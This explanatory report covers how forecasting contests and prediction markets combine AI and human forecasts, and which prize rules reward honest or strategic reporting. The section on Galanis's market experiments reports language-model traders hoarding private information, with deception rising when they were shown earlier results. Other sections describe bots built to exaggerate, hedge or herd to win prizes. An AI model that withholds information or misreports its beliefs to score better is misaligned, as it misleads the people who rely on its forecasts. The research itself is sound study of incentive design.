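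Metaculus could separate these explanations with the forecasts it already has. It could draw random teams of ten from the whole field to see the effect of skill, since those teams would be small but no better than average. It could also fit an extremizing factor to each team on half the questions and test it on the rest to see how much of the loss came from caution. If a random team of ten did as badly as all 274 even after extremizing, most of the extra bots would be adding neither skill nor independent evidence.

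### Markets of AI traders

A prediction market can also combine forecasts, and because traders can respond to the price, in principle nobody has to choose an extremizing factor. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with language models. Three agents each received private information about a security that would pay either 0 or 1, then took turns trading it. Their combined information was always enough to determine the payoff. In theory, rational traders should drive the price all the way to the correct value, whatever the starting price and however long the market stays open.

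Galanis ran 1,772 markets with four levels of difficulty. The table gives the price of the correct answer in the median market.

| Difficulty | Price of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy and medium | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |
| All markets | 0.91 |

In the easiest markets, an agent had to reason about only one other trader's information. The hardest were a version of a logic puzzle in which traders must work out what others know about what others know. People also struggle with this, and in many experiments they manage no more than two such steps. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's (2021) analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, where prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

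Accuracy did not improve significantly when the agents could post public comments, when markets ran longer, or when prompts told the agents to think ahead. In 99% of markets, the agents' public messages were on average much shorter than their private notes, which Galanis interprets as hoarding information. A short message does not necessarily hide anything, but an AI judge also rated how much each message revealed about the agent's signal. Telling agents the results of earlier markets increased deception by this measure and did not make prices more accurate.

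In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the older ones at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but their markets stayed near 50%, whereas the older models' markets had settled confidently on the wrong answer. Galanis calls this hedging, although one would also expect a price near 50% if the traders couldn't solve the puzzle.

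The difference matters to anyone who extremizes the price. A factor of 3 would turn the 0.73 of the hard markets into 0.95, which is an improvement because the traders' combined information determines the answer. The same factor would push a confidently wrong price further from the truth. A price of exactly 50% has log-odds of zero, so no factor can move it or recover the information that the traders failed to combine.

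## Choosing a winner without rewarding misreporting

An aggregator who wants to correct for strategic reporting has to guess how far entrants' reports differ from their beliefs. An organiser can avoid this guesswork by choosing prize rules under which honest reports give entrants the best chance of a reward.

### Paying every entrant by score

If entrants want money and the organiser pays each of them in proportion to a proper score, they maximise their expected pay by reporting honestly. The organiser can do this even with a fixed pot, using a formula adapted from a rule that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004. Each of n entrants receives

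(pot / n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

The score here is 1 minus the average Brier loss, so higher is better. The payments always add up to the pot and are never negative. Entrants can't change their rivals' scores, so they can raise their expected pay only by raising their own expected score.

The drawback is that everyone gets nearly the same amount. With a pot of $50,000 and 100 entrants, an average forecaster receives $500. One whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the rivals' average receives $510, and one who believes 70% but reports 80% on every question loses $5. If the rivals average a Brier score of 0.18, a bot that answers 50% to everything still receives $465.

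Organisers also have good reasons to want a single winner. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films, would have attracted so much attention without the chance to win $1 million. One large payment is cheaper to make than hundreds of small ones, and sometimes legally simpler.

Dividing the pot, or the chances of winning it, according to each entrant's share of the total score rewards hedging. In an example by Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters both believe an event has a 90% chance. If both report 90%, each has a 50% share. If one reports 80% instead, that forecaster's share falls to 49% when the event happens but rises to 65% when it doesn't. The gain is larger because both scores are low when the event doesn't happen, so a given lead is a larger part of the total. The forecaster's expected share rises to 50.9%. Subtracting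 the rivals' average score, as in the formula above, avoids the problem because an entrant's own score then counts equally whatever happens.

### Why the winner has to be partly random

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a single winner must involve some randomness to make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Without randomness, a report on one yes-or-no question can win in only four ways once the rivals' reports are fixed: always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. But an entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must win in the same cases. If 70% is one of them, an entrant who believes 70% has no reason to prefer reporting it to reporting the others. Adding questions increases the number of ways a report can win, but that number remains finite.

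The proof requires honesty to be strictly the best strategy whatever an entrant believes about its rivals, even when it knows exactly what they will report. A rule without randomness might still encourage honesty among entrants who are unsure of one another's forecasts.

### Event lotteries

In 2018 Witkowski and colleagues proposed a rule called ELF, short for "event lotteries". For each question, the organiser draws one entrant at random, and entrant i's chance of being the one is

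(1/n) × (1 + own score on the question − average score of the others).

This method uses the payment formula to set each entrant's chance of winning a lottery, rather than an amount of money. The entrant who wins the most lotteries takes the prize.

Suppose two entrants forecast one question. The first believes the event has a 70% chance, and the second reports 50%. The table gives the first entrant's chance of winning.

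| Report | If the event happens (70%) | If it does not (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 38% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 60.5% | 30.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |

If the first entrant reports r, its overall chance of winning the prize is 0.52 − (r − 0.7)²/2, which is highest when it honestly reports 0.7. Honesty is best whatever the rival reports, because the rival's score only raises or lowers that chance by an amount the first entrant can't influence. Entrants' attitudes to risk don't matter either, since all of them prefer a higher chance of the prize.

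Under this lottery, however, the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than in a coin toss. In a highest-score-wins contest, the honest report would have won 70% of the time, but so would any other report above 50%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one question and two entrants, under mild technical conditions, any rule that picks the more accurate forecaster more often than this lottery must either fail to make honest reporting strictly optimal or sometimes favour the less accurate forecaster.

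A lottery can also give the most accurate forecaster a better chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, describe an event with a 50% chance and three honest entrants who report 50%, 90% and 10%. If the highest score wins, the entrant who correctly reports 50% can never win, because one of the others is always closer to the outcome. The event lottery gives that entrant a 38.7% chance of winning and each of the others 30.7%.

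With more questions, the organiser could average each entrant's chances and hold a single lottery. That is honest even when the questions depend on one another, but it never gets any better at finding the best forecaster. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, one entrant always reports 50% and the other always reports 100%. As the number of questions grows, the overconfident entrant's chance of winning settles at 37.5% and stays there. Counting lottery wins solves this, because luck in the separate draws averages out. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the most accurate entrant's chance of winning then approaches 1 as independent questions are added. (In this longer version of their paper, they call the counting rule I-ELF and use the name ELF for the single lottery. Here ELF means the counting rule.)

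Honesty under ELF depends on the questions being independent. One more lottery win never hurts, so an entrant should normally try to maximise the chance of winning each lottery. But suppose one election result would make an event happen and also make the race for the prize close, so that a lottery win is worth twice as much to the entrant if the event happens. The entrant then cares twice as much about that case. Someone who believes 70% should report

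(2 × 0.7) / (2 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 82%.

### How many questions event lotteries need

The draws add so much noise that ELF needs far more questions than an ordinary ranking. If the two entrants above answer 100 independent questions like the first, the informed entrant wins about 66% of the time under ELF, compared with about 98% in a highest-score-wins contest with honest reports. ELF would need roughly 2,800 questions to reach 98%.

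A large field makes this much worse, because with n entrants, no one's chance of winning any one lottery can exceed 2/n. Frongillo and colleagues consider a perfect forecaster, who reports 100% for events that are certain to happen, competing against rivals who always report 0%. With 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, compared with just under 1% for each rival. On 297 questions, the number in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, the perfect forecaster can expect about six lottery wins, but at least one of the 99 rivals will probably get seven or more by luck. As a result, the perfect forecaster takes the prize only about 20% of the time.

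Witkowski and colleagues' original guarantee required a number of questions that grew with the square of the number of entrants, n. Frongillo and colleagues estimated that this meant around a million questions for 100 entrants. By comparison, the 2017 Kaggle basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 questions. Frongillo and colleagues tightened the proof so that the requirement grows as n log n, and showed that it cannot grow more slowly for ELF or for a wider class of honest rules that award one point per question.

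De Vries (2026) also simulated these contests in *The randomness in prediction tournaments*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The simulations confirmed that an organiser would need an unrealistic number of questions to be confident of picking the best forecaster, particularly when the leading entrants were close in skill.

### A random choice that favours high totals

Frongillo and colleagues get by with fewer questions in large fields by accepting reports that are only approximately honest. They adapt a family of machine-learning methods called Follow the Regularized Leader. In the best-known version, Multiplicative Weights, the organiser adds up each entrant's scores and draws one winner, with

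chance of winning proportional to exp(η × total score).

The organiser chooses a positive number η. If η is close to zero, all forecasters have nearly the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the one with the highest total almost always wins. Adding random noise to every total and giving the prize to the highest resulting total works in much the same way.

In an ordinary contest a tiny change in score can decide who wins, but here it changes the chance of winning only slightly. If η is small, that chance rises almost linearly with the score over the range that one question can affect, so an entrant does best by maximising the expected score, as with proportional payment. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η away from the entrant's belief is strictly dominated, meaning some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals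 do.

The table shows the effects of different values of η in a contest with 100 entrants. The third column gives the best report for an entrant who believes 70%, has only a small chance of winning and faces rivals who all report 50%. The last column gives the chance of winning for an entrant who finishes 6 points ahead of 99 tied rivals, a lead of 0.02 per question over 297 questions.

| η | Proven limit on misreporting | Best report for a belief of 70% | Leader's chance of winning |
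|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 percentage point | 70.02% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 20 points | 70.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 80 points | 71.8% | 3.2% |
| 1 | none | 81% | 80% |

In this example, misreporting is far smaller than the proven limit, so an organiser could probably use a larger η than the theorem suggests. But a value large enough to give the leader a good chance of winning also leads to substantial exaggeration again. Frongillo and colleagues leave open what value would stop entrants from strategising in practice. They point out that even a small gain from misreporting could lead entrants to spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their forecasts.

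The main advantage over ELF is that the number of questions required grows only as log n. According to the proofs, the numbers of questions in the next table are enough for a 95% chance of choosing an entrant whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Rule | 100 entrants | 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone were honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |
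| ELF | 444,000 | 5.6 million |

The required number of questions grows at the same rate whether forecasters are strategic or honest, so Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does not make the contest less efficient here. However, the guarantee for Multiplicative Weights still requires about 100 times as many questions as an honest contest. The proofs cover the worst case, and many contests would need fewer.

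A tolerance of 0.1 is also very loose. On the test questions that Turtel and colleagues used, a forecaster who always gave the base rate scored within 0.04 of the best trained models, and so would count as an acceptable winner. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 would multiply every number in the table by 100, to sizes that no AI tournament comes close to.

The method may be better suited to an organisation that repeatedly chooses which forecaster to follow. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the organisation makes a new draw before each question, using the scores so far, its average score will eventually be almost as good as the best forecaster's honest beliefs would have earned. This holds even if forecasters misreport now to be chosen later. With ten forecasters, the average shortfall after 100,000 questions is guaranteed to be at most about 0.03. An organisation could ask AI systems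 that many questions, but it would have to wait to learn the outcomes.

### Questions that depend on one another

These guarantees assume independent questions. No selection rule can reliably find the best forecaster when every answer depends on one election. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) ask how much dependence between questions a contest can tolerate.

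The paper allows each question to depend strongly on a group of up to b questions, including itself. Knowing all the outcomes outside the group must change the question's probability by less than a fixed small amount. In the paper's example of local elections in the United States, races in the same state form a group because they share ballot measures and statewide candidates, while national issues have a weaker influence on races in every state.

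Multiplicative Weights remains approximately honest under these conditions, but the number of questions required for the guarantee grows with b². With 100 entrants and the same loose target, the formula gives about 390,000 questions for b = 1 and 39 million for b = 10. This increase may be pessimistic. If the questions came in separate groups of ten, and all the questions in a group always resolved the same way, the contest would in effect have a tenth as many independent questions. It would then probably need ten times as many questions, rather than a hundred times as many.

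The limit on outside influence is probably a bigger obstacle. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires that outcomes outside a question's group together change its probability by no more than half a percentage point. In a close local race, results from other states would often change it by much more. The theorem shows that some dependence is manageable in principle, but few real sets of political questions would meet its conditions.

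### Scoring against the most accurate peers

Srinivasan and colleagues try to avoid random prizes. They argue that contests reward misreporting mainly because outcomes are noisy. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, while one who said 50% gets 0.25 (lower is better). An organiser who knew the true probability could score both forecasts against 5%, and the better forecaster would win easily.

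Organisers don't know the true probability, but they can estimate it from the forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues call their method WOMAC, for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". It works as follows for each entrant and each question:

1. Set aside the entrant's own forecasts and the question being scored.
2. Use the outcomes of the other questions to learn how much weight each remaining entrant deserves.
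3. Apply those weights to the remaining entrants' forecasts on the question, which gives a reference probability.
4. Score the entrant by the squared distance between their forecast and the reference.

The entrant with the lowest total wins. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer to use a simple average of the forecasts by the most accurate few per cent of the other entrants as the reference. If that average were 4% in the example above, the forecaster who said 6% would get 0.0004 and the one who said 50% would get 0.21. Outcomes affect these scores only by determining whose forecasts are included in the average.

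Their main theorem on incentives shows that honesty is an equilibrium in an ideal contest, where the organiser scores everyone against the true probability. Each entrant thinks the truth is most likely to be near their own estimate and equally likely to lie on either side. The others' forecasts are scattered symmetrically around the truth, wherever it is. An entrant who reports something other than their own estimate is therefore less likely to be closest to the truth.

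This is consistent with Witkowski and colleagues' proof that rules need randomness to keep entrants honest, because here the entrants don't know exactly what their rivals will report. If they did, picking the report closest to the true probability would not keep them honest, even if the judge knew that probability exactly. Suppose an entrant knows that its only rival will report 75% and, after taking that into account, thinks the true probability follows a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An honest report of 70% has a 69% chance of being closer to the truth than the rival's report, but a report of 74% has an 82% chance.

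The theorem also doesn't prove that entrants do best by reporting honestly under WOMAC, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that its complexity makes the incentives hard to analyse directly. Entrants who want to win under WOMAC should try to match the reference, which may differ from the truth. An entrant's forecast never affects their own reference, but it affects everyone else's if the entrant is among the most accurate. With 1,683 entrants and a reference made from the top 5%, each forecast in the reference counts for about 1/84 of the average. With 20 entrants, the top 5% is a single forecaster, who could report an unusual forecast to worsen the others' scores.

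The theorem also depends on assumptions about what entrants believe. It applies, for example, when they have no shared starting point and their estimates follow a bell curve around the truth. If everyone starts from the same base rate, an entrant may gain by moving away from it, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model. De Vries says WOMAC has an honest equilibrium, which is more than Srinivasan and colleagues prove.

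### Tests on past contests

There is better evidence that WOMAC identifies skilled forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues applied it to two earlier contests. In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. From the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by a US intelligence research agency, they kept 58 questions and the 304 forecasters who had answered at least half of them.

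The researchers picked between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on those, and checked how well the scores predicted ordinary Brier scores on ten other questions. They did this 150 times for each number of questions. In both contests, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on the other questions better than ordinary Brier scores did, though the gain was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The advantage also shrank as the number of questions used for scoring grew.

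The results hardly depended on how many top forecasters were included in the reference or on the size of the field, which ranged from 100 to 1,683. In every setting de Vries simulated, WOMAC also picked the best forecaster more often than event lotteries did.

None of this tests whether people would report honestly under WOMAC, because the forecasters in both datasets were responding to other rules. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that old forecasts can't show how a new rule would change behaviour. If WOMAC had decided the prize, some entrants might have spent their time guessing what the top forecasters would say.

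### When the best peers are AI systems with shared errors

WOMAC's theory assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the true probability. Srinivasan and colleagues use this assumption to explain why it makes little difference whether the reference includes only the top 5% of forecasters or everyone, since uncorrelated errors cancel out. But a reference made from AI systems will contain any errors they share.

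Suppose the most accurate entrants are bots whose forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, and the errors of any two bots have correlation ρ. A perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, enters the same contest. The table gives the average squared distance from a reference made from nine of the bots. The figures leave out the perfect forecaster's small effect on the bots' references.

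| Correlation between the bots' errors | Perfect forecaster | One of the bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.8 | 0.0082 | 0.0022 |

With independent errors, WOMAC works as intended. At a correlation of 0.5, the perfect forecaster scores no better than the bots, and above that it scores worse. Under ordinary Brier scoring, the perfect forecaster would beat each bot by an expected 0.01 per question at any correlation. The rough estimate from Spiro's data put the correlation between the errors of three companies' models at about 0.5, with plausible values from 0.3 to 0.7, so this could easily matter in practice. Errors would probably be more correlated among bots that run on the same model.

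Srinivasan and colleagues think WOMAC is unlikely to turn into a game of predicting other people's predictions, because it chooses the reference group by accuracy against real outcomes. That keeps out poor forecasters who happen to agree, but it would not keep out the bots in this example, which are the most accurate entrants apart from the perfect forecaster. Adding more questions would make it clearer that the perfect forecaster is the best, but it would not help, because that forecaster's forecasts still could not enter its own reference.

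The rule would then encourage herding. A developer whose system forecasts 70%, but who expects the leading bots to average 80%, would score better by reporting 80%. The developer could get much the same result without adjusting any forecasts by switching to the model that most of the leaders use. If the leaders mostly copy market prices, copying the market would also be a good strategy, and a bot with better information than the market would lose points for using it.

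An organiser could reduce the problem by allowing only one bot per underlying model into each reference group, though models from different companies also share mistakes. The organiser could also use the more general version of WOMAC, which fits a regression to the outcomes. Unlike a plain average, the regression could remove a bias that affects every question, such as overestimating the chance of a Yes. Srinivasan and colleagues say regression works well when there are more questions than entrants. Metaculus' spring tournament met that condition, with 297 questions and 173 bots, but that is fewer than two questions per bot, which would make the fitted weights unreliable.

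Before using the rule, the organiser could also test for this problem by scoring every bot in an earlier AI tournament against both outcomes and WOMAC references, then looking for bots that do well only against the references. If those bots mostly ran on the same models as the leaders, WOMAC would be rewarding agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues' two datasets can't show whether this happens, because both came from contests between human forecasters.

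### Why organisers have not adopted these rules

As of 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either ELF or the randomised selection by Frongillo and colleagues. They tested WOMAC only by rescoring old contests. Witkowski and colleagues note that an organiser could run an event lottery in a spreadsheet, so difficulty of use does not explain the lack of adoption, at least for that method. The rule also works for questions with several possible answers or a numerical one, and it can rank all entrants by lottery wins. The organiser only has to wait until all the forecasts are in before making the draws.

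The method for choosing a winner must use a score with a worst possible value, such as the Brier score. The logarithmic score has none, so it could produce negative chances of winning. The choice of score also affects who counts as the better forecaster. If the true probability is 70%, a report of 51% has a better expected Brier score than a report of 90%, but the report of 90% does better under the spherical score, which also has a worst possible value.

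Srinivasan and colleagues blame the randomness. An organiser would have to tell the entrant with the best score, perhaps by a clear margin, that someone else had won the prize in a random draw. Strong forecasters might also see little point in entering a contest in which the best of 100 entrants has a 3% chance of winning.

Awarding the prize by lottery might not remove AI developers' incentive to misreport, because many of them want a high place on a public leaderboard more than the prize money. If the organiser still publishes a ranking by total score, a developer who cares about that ranking has the same reason to exaggerate or hedge as before. To remove that reason, the organiser would have to rank entrants by lottery wins instead, and customers would learn much less from that ranking about which system forecasts best.

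## Relative scores, visible forecasts and multiple entries

Organisers of AI tournaments have not adopted lotteries or peer-based references, but most use relative scores, which compare an entrant with its rivals or with a market price. Such a score can keep honest reporting optimal, but whether it does in practice depends on how the organiser turns scores into prizes, what entrants can see and how many entries one operator controls.

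### Subtracting the rivals' average

Metaculus ranks bots by a relative score, the peer score. To calculate it for a question, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability an entrant gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average of the other entrants' logarithms, and multiplies by 100. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

As in the formula for sharing a fixed pot, the subtraction doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because an entrant can't change its rivals' scores. This assumes that rivals can't see its report and react. Suppose an entrant believes 70% and everyone else reports 60%. An honest report earns 15.4 points if the event happens and loses 28.8 if it doesn't, an average gain of 2.2. A report of 80% earns 28.8 or loses 69.3, an average loss of 0.7.

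Relative scores are useful because entrants often answer different questions, some harder than others. Dominus cites simulations in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared several scores by how well their rankings matched forecasters' true skill. The rank correlation was 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score, 0.81 for the peer score and 0.91 for the score ForecastBench uses, a Brier score adjusted for each question's difficulty.

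A relative score can change even if the forecasts don't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench's market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024. The questions in the pool had become harder on average, and the benchmark uses that average to convert relative scores into its index. Similarly, a bot's peer score rises if weak bots join the tournament.

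### The rules of three current contests

The table shows how three contests that accept AI forecasters treat scores, prizes, visible forecasts and entries.

| | FutureEval seasonal tournament | Metaculus Cup | ForecastBench tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Peer score when the question closes | Peer score averaged over the time the question is open | Brier score adjusted for difficulty; on market questions, relative to the market price |
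| Reward | Share of about $50,000 | Share of a $5,000 pool, part of it for comments; bots can't win | Place on a public leaderboard |
| Can entrants see a consensus? | Not from rival bots, but possibly from other sites | Yes, after any hidden period | Yes, a market price from ten days earlier |
| Entries | One prize-eligible bot per user | One per person | Some developers have several |

In its competitions, Metaculus (2025) by default applies a standard prize formula, disqualifies anyone who enters more than once and makes bots ineligible for prizes. FutureEval is an exception to the rule on bots. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) bars developers from having a "human in the loop" and requires them to let staff inspect their code.

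In its first bot tournament in 2024, Metaculus barred developers from letting their own view of a question influence the bot, and from previewing forecasts on open questions and then changing the bot. These rules prevent a developer from choosing one question by hand for a gamble, but a developer can still write a formula that moves every forecast further from rivals' likely forecasts.

*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the call for entries by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, offers public recognition but no cash prize. ForecastBench's headline score is the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, originally described the index as strictly proper. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that this was a mistake.

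The error is easiest to see with one question, where a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 from reporting 70% but 70 from reporting 100%. Taking the square root does not change the rankings, so it adds no new distortion for developers who care about rank. Over hundreds of questions, it also makes little difference to developers who want the highest expected index, because luck moves their average Brier score much less than it does on a single question.

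### Prizes that grow with the square of the score

Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores, squares the total if it is positive, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Entrants with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus squares the totals to reward entrants for answering every question and for answering early. But under this rule, entrants want to maximize their expected prize, which is not the same as maximizing their expected score.

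Suppose an entrant and its only rival compete on one question. Both believe the event has a 60% chance, and the rival reports 60%. For simplicity, the score is 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The table gives the entrant's lead over the rival. The expected prize is the average squared lead, counting negative leads as zero.

| Report | Lead if the event happens (60%) | Lead if it does not (40%) | Expected prize |
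|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | −0.64 | 0.015 |
| 0 | −0.84 | 0.36 | 0.052 |

An honest report earns nothing because it gets the same score as the rival's. Reporting 0 or 1 is better, since a negative score costs no money. The entrant does best by betting on the outcome it considers less likely. A report of 0 succeeds less often than a report of 1, but it gains 2.25 times as much when it succeeds, because the rival's 60% is further from 0 than from 1. Squaring the gain makes the prize about five times as large, which more than makes up for the lower chance.

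Many independent questions weaken this incentive. Suppose an entrant agrees with the field that each of 297 events has a 60% chance. Its best plan is to shift every forecast by about five percentage points, which gives an expected squared lead of 0.07. That figure hardly changes with the number of questions, because more questions increase both the possible gain from luck and the expected loss from the shifts. A skilled entrant who beats the field by 0.02 per question ends up about 6 points ahead, for a squared lead of about 35. The first entrant can therefore expect only a tiny share of the money.

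Metaculus accepts that entrants with peer scores near zero could win slightly more by exaggerating their forecasts, but considers the formula "effectively proper" for the top quartile in a long enough tournament. The spring 2026 results can be used to estimate the size of this distortion. The winner scored 5,442 points, and luck moved a bot's total by about 630 points, judging by the confidence intervals Metaculus published for the top ten bots.

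Suppose a bot thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening, and all its rivals report 60%. The report that maximises its expected squared total is about 70.2% if it expects to match the winner's total, and about 72% if it expects to finish level with the field. In a contest of 60 questions, the length of Metaculus' fortnightly MiniBench, a bot that expects to finish level should report about 77%. These figures treat the value of a squared point as fixed and ignore any wish to finish first, which could be a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

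The problem returns when questions depend on one another, because a single bet can then change the total score a lot. Metaculus therefore gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated. Without these weights, the top ten bots in spring would have been the same, except that eighth and tenth would have swapped places.

Some bot makers study the scoring rule closely. Metaculus found that on numeric questions whose answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores even though they had no extra information about aircraft deliveries. The forecasts were honest, since fractional answers were impossible, and Metaculus changed the question format. But developers who notice such details could also notice ways to exploit a prize formula.

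### Scores for improving on a market price

A score measured against rivals rewards a bot for copying a good market price if the rivals are worse than the market. An organiser can avoid this by scoring bots against the market instead. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this for AI agents on Polymarket questions. Its "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier loss minus the agent's. If the price is 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

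The agent can't control the market price, so honesty is still optimal. Copying the price scores zero. Adding random noise to the copied price lowers the average score by the variance of the noise, whether or not the price is right. For example, noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points lowers it by 0.0025 per question.

The paper's leaderboard is simulated, and the real model names on it are placeholders. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran 50 rounds of seven questions, or about 350 forecasts per agent.

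| Simulated agent | Average Alpha Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents with their own information | +0.0034 to +0.0049 | about 0.0036 |
| Two agents that copy the price with noise | −0.0015 and −0.0077 | 0.0017 and 0.0038 |
| Exact copy of the price | 0 | 0 |
| Random forecasts | −0.139 | 0.019 |

The benchmark easily identifies the random forecaster, but none of the three informed agents is significantly better than the market. The variance of the Alpha Score on a question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true probability, b the market price and p the forecast. If an agent's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points and the events have an even chance of happening, detecting an edge α with 80% probability takes about 0.139/α² forecasts. This is about 350 forecasts for an edge of 0.02, 1,400 for 0.01 and 5,600 for 0.005.

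The estimate for small edges is somewhat pessimistic. A perfectly accurate agent that differs from the price by 15 points has an edge of 0.0225, so an edge of 0.005 with a 15-point gap implies that most of the disagreement is noise. A perfectly accurate agent with an edge of 0.005 would differ from the price by only about seven points. For that agent, the same formula gives about 1,240 forecasts, so 350 would still be far too few.

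Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest counting only questions where the agent clearly disagrees with the market. They say bold forecasts reduce the standard error, but by their own formula bold forecasts increase it. The idea can still work, because a correct forecaster's edge grows with the square of the disagreement, while the standard error grows only in proportion to it. However, an agent could then raise its average by copying the market price wherever its edge was small, and the organiser would lose the agent's own forecasts on those questions.

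ForecastBench's tournament also subtracts the market's Brier loss on market questions, but it uses a newer price than the one entrants receive, so copying the price they receive usually scores slightly below zero.

### Market scoring rules

A market scoring rule uses the same subtraction to run a prediction market. Robin Hanson developed the idea and described its best-known version in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The market opens with a probability, such as 50%. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, they receive the new probability's score minus the score of the one it replaced.

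Suppose the current probability is 60% and a trader who believes 70% changes it to 70%. With the logarithmic score, the trader gains 0.154 if the event happens and loses 0.288 if it does not, for an expected gain of 0.022. A trader who leaves the probability alone gets nothing. Each payment is the score of the new report minus the score of the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the organiser's total payment is the score of the final probability minus that of the opening one. If the opening probability is 50%, this total can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however many people trade.

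Traders in such a market can lose money, so they can't gamble without risk as they could in a tournament. A trader who acts only once does best by reporting honestly, but one who can trade again might first move the probability in the wrong direction, let others follow, and then profit by correcting it.

Trading profit in an ordinary market depends on the size and timing of bets as well as on forecasting skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day trial in which six language models lost between 16% and 31% of their money on Kalshi, but only about 1% on average on Polymarket.

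### What hidden forecasts prevent and what they cost

Organisers hide forecasts mainly to stop copying. Metaculus says the community forecast is much better than most individuals' forecasts, so an entrant could do fairly well by repeating it. Metaculus therefore hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions, and forecasts made during that time sometimes count for more.

FutureEval has stricter conditions. In spring 2026, bots could not see one another's forecasts or the professionals'. But Metaculus says the summer tournament took some questions from its main site, and others may match a contract on Polymarket. The 2024 rules allowed bots to use forecasts published elsewhere. Even if an organiser hides entrants' forecasts from one another, bots may still find public forecasts on the same questions.

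Foresight Arena relies on cryptography rather than trust in the organiser. Before the deadline, each agent submits a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the number, and a program checks that they match the code. This prevents rivals from reading the forecasts in time to copy them and the agent from changing them later.

The drawback of hiding forecasts is that forecasters can't learn from each other. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters each have independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Using only their own evidence, each would report 70% or 30%. The table gives the expected Brier loss of several forecasts the organiser could publish.

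| Published forecast | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| One forecaster's report, made alone | 0.210 |
| Average of two hidden reports | 0.193 |
| Average of two reports, if the second forecaster sees the first | 0.188 |
| Two hidden reports, combined correctly | 0.181 |
| The second forecaster's report alone, after seeing the first | 0.181 |

An organiser who knows how to combine the reports loses nothing by hiding them from other forecasters. One who only averages them does slightly better if the second forecaster can see the first one's report. Forecasters who can talk to each other, as FutureEval's professionals could, can also correct factual errors and divide up the research, which an organiser can't do for them afterwards. But hiding forecasts made the consensus more accurate in Da and Huang's experiment on Estimize.

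Visible forecasts also create a reason to wait. In the example, the second forecaster's expected loss falls from 0.210 to 0.181. Under a relative score, that improvement lowers the first forecaster's score, so both would rather go second. The Metaculus Cup encourages early forecasts by averaging scores over the time a question is open. An entrant who expects a positive score gains by starting sooner, because time without a forecast counts as zero. Entrants can also learn from each other, and Metaculus advised them in 2025 to check the comments and the community forecast.

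Averaging a forecaster's score only over the time until a question resolves can reward misreporting. For example, the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes early, but No only at the end. An early Yes would therefore give the first forecasts much more weight than a No would, and entrants would gain by reporting nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time left after an early resolution as zero and including it in the average.

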